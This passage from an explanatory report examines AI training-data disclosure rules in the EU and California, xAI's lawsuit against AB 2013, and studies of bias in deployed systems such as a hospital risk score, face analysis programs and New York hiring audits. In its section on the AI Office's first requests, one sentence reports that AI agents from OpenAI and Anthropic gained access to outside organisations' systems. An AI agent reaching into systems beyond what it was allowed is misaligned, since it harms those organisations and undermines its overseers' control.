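- Processing: how the provider respected limits on text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

Some fields are very coarse. A provider can give the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Large providers have to list the top 10% of crawled domains by the amount of content taken from them. No field covers the ages of the people in the data or the instructions given to labellers.

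In the hiring example, the AI company would have to publish a summary for its base model, but the vendor probably wouldn't have to publish one for its fine-tuned version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 200,000 applications takes far less. The applicant could therefore read about the web pages used to train the base model, but not about the scored applications used to fine-tune it.

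The vendor instead comes under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools. It has to document where its data came from and how it prepared them, examine them for possible biases, and make sure they are sufficiently representative. It also has to give deployers relevant information about the datasets. The system must log events automatically, and the vendor and the supermarket must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can demand these records, but the public has no general right to see them.

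These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A person rejected by a hiring tool today can't rely on them.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement for public summaries by fining providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

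### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or similar content. Developers have to post information about their training data on their own websites before they make such a system available to Californians, even free of charge. The law reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces a court order that lists the twelve required topics:

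1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose.
3. The number of data points, for which a range or estimate is enough.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether any data have copyright, trademark or patent protection, or are all in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
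9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why.
10. When the data were collected, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

For labelled data, the fourth item means only the types of labels, so a developer probably wouldn't have to publish its scoring sheet. The law is unlikely to cover the hiring tool anyway, because the tool returns a score and generates no content.

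Legislators softened the bill before passing it. The final text requires only a "high-level summary" in whatever form the developer chooses. Shen and colleagues point out that California's privacy disclosures also had no standard form and that critics called them "functionally useless".

AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but they can't collect penalties and must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. A novelist whose books were copied for training would have to show a loss from not being told about the copying, which is harder than showing a loss from the copying itself. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports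 that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

The statements published so far are general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's statement covers its systems together and names broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The statement says collection began around 2018. The statement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether either company trained on her drawings learns only that the company uses material from the internet. Readers also can't tell which data went into which OpenAI model, because the company's statement groups its systems together.

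Few other laws go this far. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" systems to be able to give an overview of the training data where technically feasible. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to explain the source, size, type and labelling rules of their training data, but only to regulators, on request. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also known as transparency laws, mainly concern developers' safety plans and serious incidents.

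### How researchers grade the European summaries

The standard template makes the European summaries easier to compare. Blankvoort and colleagues split it into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address and whether that address leads to someone responsible. The two lead researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the assessments on its website. The method has four steps:

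1. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0).
2. The evaluator multiplies the score by a weight that reflects the question's importance. The weights run from 1 to 25, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*.
3. The questions feed into two overall scores. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.
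4. The researchers combine the results from eight sections and convert them into grades, from A+ for 95% or more down to F for less than 25%.

If a section had two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a summary that answered only the minor one would score 1 out of 26, or about 4%. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement. They also reward providers for filling in optional fields by treating those fields as mandatory, so a mediocre grade doesn't by itself mean a provider broke the law. In the first round, one researcher did the scoring and the other checked it. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of how well two independent evaluators would agree.

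The grades also don't measure whether a summary is accurate. The researchers assume it is correct unless it contradicts itself or contrary evidence emerges, so a provider that left out a dataset could still earn an A. The template also requires little from a company with simple sources. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data for its image model, could leave most of the form empty without losing points.

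### From five summaries to eighty

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No full count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

In January, five months after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries. Four came from smaller organisations, and the fifth was a Microsoft file that resembled the template but didn't mention the law. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Most of the large developers published their first summaries between January and the week fines became possible. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement prompted more of them to publish than the duty itself did, although some of the increase reflects new models.

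The rate of compliance has not clearly improved since then. The lab had found summaries for 39 of the 59 cases on its lists (66%) in August, and for 80 of 126 (63%) in December. These percentages are rough because one summary can cover several models, and the lab decides which models need their own. Some of the 80 were also published before they were due. Microsoft, for example, had until 2027 to publish its summaries for old models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2.

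The number of models counted as missing a summary is probably too low. The December list in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has no Chinese models among its 80 entries, even though in August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies that had recently released models without a summary that it could find. MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary in August, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

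By 2 December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Most provided at least some of the required information, but many were of little practical use.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The results for seven large or well-known developers are similar to one another, apart from the number of models without a summary.

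| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

The best grades went to Pleias, a French company, and to two open projects, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. All three received an A+ for the usefulness of at least one summary.

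Some of the low grades are averages of a high score for the opening section and very low scores for the middle ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 100% for the usefulness of its general information and 0% for its section on crawled websites. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it follows all laws on personal information.

### What the summaries leave out

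The most important omission is the names of the crawled websites. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the sites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl but not which of its dated releases they used, so a publisher can't look up whether its pages were included. Some, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them in robots.txt.

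Vague wording can make a filled-in field useless. Anthropic wrote that it collected "some data" up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it filtered the data for that model. The summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse, although removing illegal content is one of the few things the template specifically covers. This omission doesn't establish that xAI left such images in the data.

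It can also be unclear which model a summary describes. Google published one document for a family of models, despite significant differences in how it trained them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate documents for models in the same family, which revealed differences between them. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may not have needed one for Sol if the two are versions of the same model, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the models' lineage.

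The documents were hard to find, and a shop manager with an hour to spare would probably have missed them. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the lab found some of the other providers' pages almost by accident.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered two separate lines of inquiry. One concerned the safety of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and was directed mainly at companies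 that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary. A provider that gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules.

The safety inquiries have attracted more attention. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, disclosed that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems over the summer. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

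Much less is public about the missing summaries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the AI Office briefed an advisory body on its enforcement work on 16 November. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the office was still investigating compliance with the summary rule in early December. None of these accounts mentions a fine. Information requests can still give the office more than a public summary would, because it can demand documents that outsiders never see.

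### What companies disclose by choice

The best-known measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. In 2023, developers met only about a fifth of the data indicators on average, and in 2025 the researchers again listed training data among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

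The average score fell in 2025 partly because the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company could therefore have received a lower score, or brought the average down, while disclosing as much as the year before.

IBM led the 2025 index with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Yet the AI Accountability Lab found no European summary for any of four IBM models that it believes require one. xAI had published summaries for both of the models that the lab graded, and earned about the same marks as its larger rivals. Companies can apparently score well on the index without publishing the required summaries, or score poorly and still publish them. The comparison is loose, since the index scored companies a year earlier and covers far more than data.

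Shen and colleagues' more basic reservation about the index is that it's often unclear what a higher score on a given indicator is supposed to achieve. A company may earn a point for publishing the size of a dataset, for example, but that doesn't help a person find out whether her medical records are in it.

### Three gaps, and the example of food labels

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between transparency laws and their goals. The specification gap is the difference between what a law obliges developers to disclose and what its goal requires. For example, neither AB 2013 nor the European summary provides the sample needed to judge whether data are representative. The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes sure that companies publish the information and that it is true. The impact gap remains when companies publish accurate information but it has no effect.

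Supporters of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well American food labelling works. Several laws and two main agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture, govern the labels. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later stopped random checks. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

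Private lawsuits haven't filled the gap. US federal law lets competitors sue over a false label, but not consumers. Shen and colleagues cite the juice maker POM Wonderful as having successfully sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice, but POM only won the right to bring the case and then lost before a jury.

Checking an AI developer's data is harder than checking the vitamins in a carton of juice. An inspector can buy the juice and send it to a laboratory, but nobody can reliably reconstruct a whole training set from a model's behaviour, as the tests of finished models show. The food agencies also employ many scientists, whereas few government bodies have much expertise in AI. Shen and colleagues think the EU's template, designated enforcer and large fines make its enforcement better than California's, but they doubt that the required information is detailed enough.

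Their example of the impact gap is American home loans, where borrowers can face 50 different disclosure forms and predatory lending continues. They recommend designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already interprets the European summaries in this way. A manager can compare its grades for OpenAI and Mistral in a minute, which would be impossible with the documents alone. It is unknown whether any customer has changed suppliers because of a poor grade such as a D+.

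### The companies' objections

The companies' strongest commercial argument against disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. Large developers use similar methods and much of the same web text, so their choice of other sources, and how much of each to use, can give them an advantage. In its appeal against AB 2013, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would "gut the AI industry".

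California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. But the more a summary leaves out to protect secrets, the less it can help customers, which supports the companies' other complaint, that nobody needs these documents. A full list of crawled domains would be useful to both publishers and competitors.

Disclosure also creates legal risk. A developer that names a collection of pirated books gives their authors evidence to use in court. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate copyright infringement, while the penalty for failing to disclose under AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. The European summaries fit this prediction. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of them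 mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training, although Reddit, for instance, had sued Anthropic for allegedly copying users' comments.

This is a good reason to expect incomplete disclosure, but it doesn't justify leaving disclosure voluntary. If a company used the material lawfully, naming it does limited harm. If the use was unlawful, letting the company withhold that information would protect it from the people whose rights it infringed. The harder cases are those where the courts haven't yet decided whether the use was lawful.

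Disclosure rules can be harder on small developers, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and record-keeping. A Californian bill, AB 412, would have made developers keep track of copyrighted works in their data. It stalled in 2025, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed because it saw the bill as a threat to small developers (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). AB 2013 also has no exemption for small companies or open models, but its demands are much lighter.

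### xAI's lawsuit against California

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to block it. The company makes three constitutional claims: that the law forces it to speak, that disclosure would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague to follow. The compelled speech claim has the widest consequences. American courts protect companies from being forced to make some kinds of statements, and the outcome depends largely on how strict a test the courts apply.

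| Test | What it requires | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling public interest and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge, provisionally |
| More relaxed review | Broadly, factual and uncontroversial disclosure without an undue burden | California and several of its supporters |

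District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing between AI products. A customer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence its models' opinions and cited a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that the phrase came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that the law does not restrict which data a developer may use.

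The ruling is more cautious than "upholds" in JD Supra's headline suggests. Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it would probably win. He wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" and that further evidence might reveal the "limited utility" of high-level summaries. But he thought it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use them. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues somewhat supports this view, although its participants saw accurate ratings of data quality, not a paragraph about publicly available information.

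xAI, which has since been renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's supporters there include free-speech scholars and AI researchers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the companies control almost all information about how their systems work and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, or S.T.O.P., compares the summaries to ingredient labels. A brief from researchers and two AI policy groups, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), warns that undisclosed data can conceal personal, copyrighted or illegal material.

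At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law doesn't limit the summary to the twelve topics it lists. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concerns that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though even some of the law's defenders consider this unlikely.

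xAI's conduct in Europe weakens its claim that such disclosure is intolerable, since it has published summaries there for two models. The claim isn't baseless, because the summaries with middling grades leave out much of what a competitor would want, and a company can object to a Californian law while complying with a European one. But xAI will find it harder to argue that any account of its sources would ruin it.

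Another reason to doubt that disclosure is too burdensome is that small, open developers have completed the European template, so its length can't be what is stopping Google. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field for its Apertus models and received the highest marks of the first five assessed. Hugging Face and the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash also produced serious attempts before any of the six best-known developers had published one.

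They also risked less by disclosing, because developers who already publish their data have no secret sources to protect. Nvidia and the German company Aleph Alpha are better comparisons, because both sell AI products and have competitors. Nvidia earned a B for the transparency of its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, and Aleph Alpha earned an A+ for its Kolibri-1. Both disclosed more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did on the same form.

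## Transparency and bias in systems already in use

To find out whether openness reduces bias, researchers have to study systems that affect real people, because a developer can get a good grade for its training-data summary and still have models that treat people unfairly. They have done this in a few cases, which differ in what became visible: the data behind a system, tests of its outputs, or legally required paperwork.

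### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind.

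The researchers got their data from a large hospital that used the algorithm, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They could see the algorithm's inputs, the quantity it predicted, its scores, and the patients' later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

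The fault was label bias. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care for the same number of illnesses, partly because poorer patients have more trouble getting care. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

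To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Each model then rated patients it had not trained on, and the table describes the 3% it rated as highest-risk.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
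| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Because the models differed only in their labels, the experiment supports the causal claim that the choice of label nearly doubled or halved the share of Black patients.

A summary of the data's composition would not have revealed this. It might have given the number of Black patients, named insurance claims as the source, and stated that the algorithm didn't use race, which would have sounded reassuring. Naming the label would have helped more, but it was already known that the algorithm predicted costs. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they did so. Showing the harm required comparing the scores with patients' health, which took access to individual records.

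Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then used the company's records to test a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped a later version of the product would include the change, but they did not measure whether more Black patients received help as a result.

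The supermarket could try a similar study, because it has the applications, the scores and the later performance of the people it hired. But it never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done, whereas the hospital knew how ill its patients were whether or not they joined the programme.

Privacy law can also keep group membership out of the data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* describes a tool that looks for unequal treatment without this information. The Dutch education agency let researchers audit an algorithm that had assigned risk scores to students between 2012 and 2023, and they applied the tool to data on more than 250,000 of those students. It pointed to disparities between students with a non-European migration background and other students, which were already known from other evidence.

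### Face analysis before and after a public test

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender, without access to training data. In May 2017 they ran photographs of members of parliament through programs sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to about 35% of darker-skinned women.

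The companies received the paper in December 2017 with company names removed, and the results became public with the names included in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the worst-served and best-served groups.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
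|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved too, so the companies didn't have to sacrifice it to narrow the gap.

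Amazon and Kairos, in the last two rows, can't serve as a control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, and they could have improved just as fast from a worse start. The timing is better evidence that the audit mattered. IBM released its new version about two months after receiving the results, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The audit very probably prompted the fixes, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

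IBM's case also shows why outsiders need to do the testing. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

The companies suggested that better training data had helped, but outsiders never learned exactly what the new data contained. Bias therefore fell without any transparency about data, which supports publishing tests of outputs, but such tests are not enough on their own. To address the weaknesses that the audit exposed, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to their use in face recognition. A provenance record could reveal that kind of misuse, which a test of error rates can't detect.

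The improvement was also narrow. A 2019 NIST study examined 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.

### New York's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

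An auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

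In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the research team found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The supermarket could avoid the law by deciding that its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the situation "null compliance", because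 an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational because the city's fines are at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer removed an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8 and did not respond when the researchers contacted it.

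For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the only public record of any change.

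Even an honest audit can miss a bias, partly because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of 50 applicants who didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool would have advanced 52 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often have hidden ratios below 0.8.

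For tools that give scores, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 52% of men and 48% of women score above the median, the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the supermarket invites only the top tenth, which includes 13% of the men and 7% of the women, the ratio of invitation rates is 0.54. The audits cover only sex and race, so the 58-year-old applicant would learn nothing from them about age.

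The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

- The city had checked the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 possible ones.
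- Of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% went to the wrong place and never reached the department.
- The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints during this period. Given where most of the test calls ended up, the small number is poor evidence that employers were following the law. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

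Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has changed the amount of discrimination in hiring. Nobody measured it systematically before the law took effect, employers choose whether they are covered, and those with bad results have reason to keep them private. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) now requires research into how such tools affect employees.

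Connecticut has chosen notices over audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that from October 2027 its employers will have to tell applicants the name and purpose of a hiring tool, which personal data it analyses and where those data come from. The requirement covers only data about the applicant, so the notice needn't mention the 200,000 old applications behind the supermarket's tool. But courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test. Illinois has required employers to give notice of their use of AI since January 2026, but has postponed the rules on what a notice must contain.

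### Training data in medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration authorises AI medical devices before their makers can sell them and publishes a summary for each. In a 2024 review of 692 of these devices, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% gave no ages. These figures cover the studies submitted for authorisation, whose participants may differ from the people in the training data. A hospital therefore often can't tell from the summary whether a device was developed or tested on patients like its own.

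Another federal rule went further for the predictive tools built into electronic health records. From January 2025, it required developers of certified record software to show users a list of "source attributes" for the tools they supply, covering what each tool predicts, how well its training data represent different groups, and how the developer tested it for fairness. The entry on what the tool predicts would have been the most useful one for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a broader cut in regulation. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to find out whether hospitals used the lists to choose or correct their tools.

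### Amsterdam's welfare model

A public algorithm register is a website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has an entry for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* explains that Smart Check calculated a risk score from municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, and marked high-scoring applications for investigation.

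According to the register entry, the model uses 15 data points, and the city analysed the model for bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other characteristics. The entry describes the training data only as "historical data", so a reader can't tell which past applicants the model learned from or how officials chose whom to investigate. If officials investigated some groups more often than others, the records could contain the same kind of label bias as the health-care data.

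Besides filling in a register, the city chose a model whose workings people could inspect and brought in academics and consultants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city reweighted the training data to reduce it. The pilot's manager told reporters that he "got a good feeling" about the project, according to an account hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

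In the pilot, with real applicants, the model was biased again. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Political pressure grew, and the city abandoned the project.

Amsterdam's experience is evidence that openness, good intentions and a bias test before launch don't guarantee a fair system. A model can pass a test on old records and behave differently with new applicants. But the city kept measuring after launch and stopped using the system when the results were bad, so the openness may well have protected people from a biased system. It is hard to say how much the bias contributed to that decision, because the model also performed no better than the existing staff and would have been difficult to defend even without the bias.

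The city also let outsiders check the model for bias without seeing anyone's file. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing it. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over the records of the people it had flagged, so the reporters supplied their tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests properly. A hiring vendor could offer an auditor the same arrangement.

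### Systems behind reported incidents

Few systems that have caused public concern are as open as Amsterdam's. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024), the Open Data Institute's study of 54 such systems, shows that outsiders can usually learn little about them. The study took the systems from a public database of AI incidents, using reports from January 2022 to March 2024 that mentioned data.

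The underlying model could not be identified for 29 of the systems, so there was no way to look up its training data. These systems included seven for self-driving, five for face recognition and five for recommendations, such as Instagram's. Most of the 25 identifiable models were chatbots or image generators, whose names usually appear in the news.

Worth and colleagues then checked the 25 models against ten indicators of data transparency, taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. On average they scored two out of ten, and nine scored zero. Ten came with some information about how the developer had prepared the data or filtered out harmful material. None came with information about data licences, and only Adobe's image generator, Firefly, had any about copyrighted material.

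A single researcher did the scoring without asking the companies for corrections, and may have missed some information. The study also can't show that secrecy leads to incidents, because it has no comparison group of systems without incidents. If those systems also score two out of ten, low transparency would not explain the incidents. The study's more practical finding is that investigators often fail before they reach the data. The rejected applicant faces the same obstacle, since she would have to find out which base model the vendor used before she could read that model's public summary.

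### How to measure the effect of disclosure

None of these studies isolates the effect of data disclosure on measured bias. The label experiment supports a causal claim about training, and the repeated face analysis test supports a weaker causal claim about publishing results. The New York counts, the medical reviews and the incident study describe how much information is available, but do not measure bias before and after disclosure.

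A better design would compare the change in bias among systems whose developers start to disclose with the change among similar systems whose developers don't:

Effect = (D_after − D_before) − (N_after − N_before)

Here *D* is the average gap between groups for systems with disclosure, and *N* is the same gap for systems without it. If the gap falls from 6 points to 3 with disclosure and from 6 to 5 without it, the estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 points. The subtraction removes improvements that would have happened anyway, if both sets of systems would have changed at the same rate without disclosure. Raji and Buolamwini had three of the four numbers this calculation needs, but lacked the 2017 result for the companies that the first audit left out.

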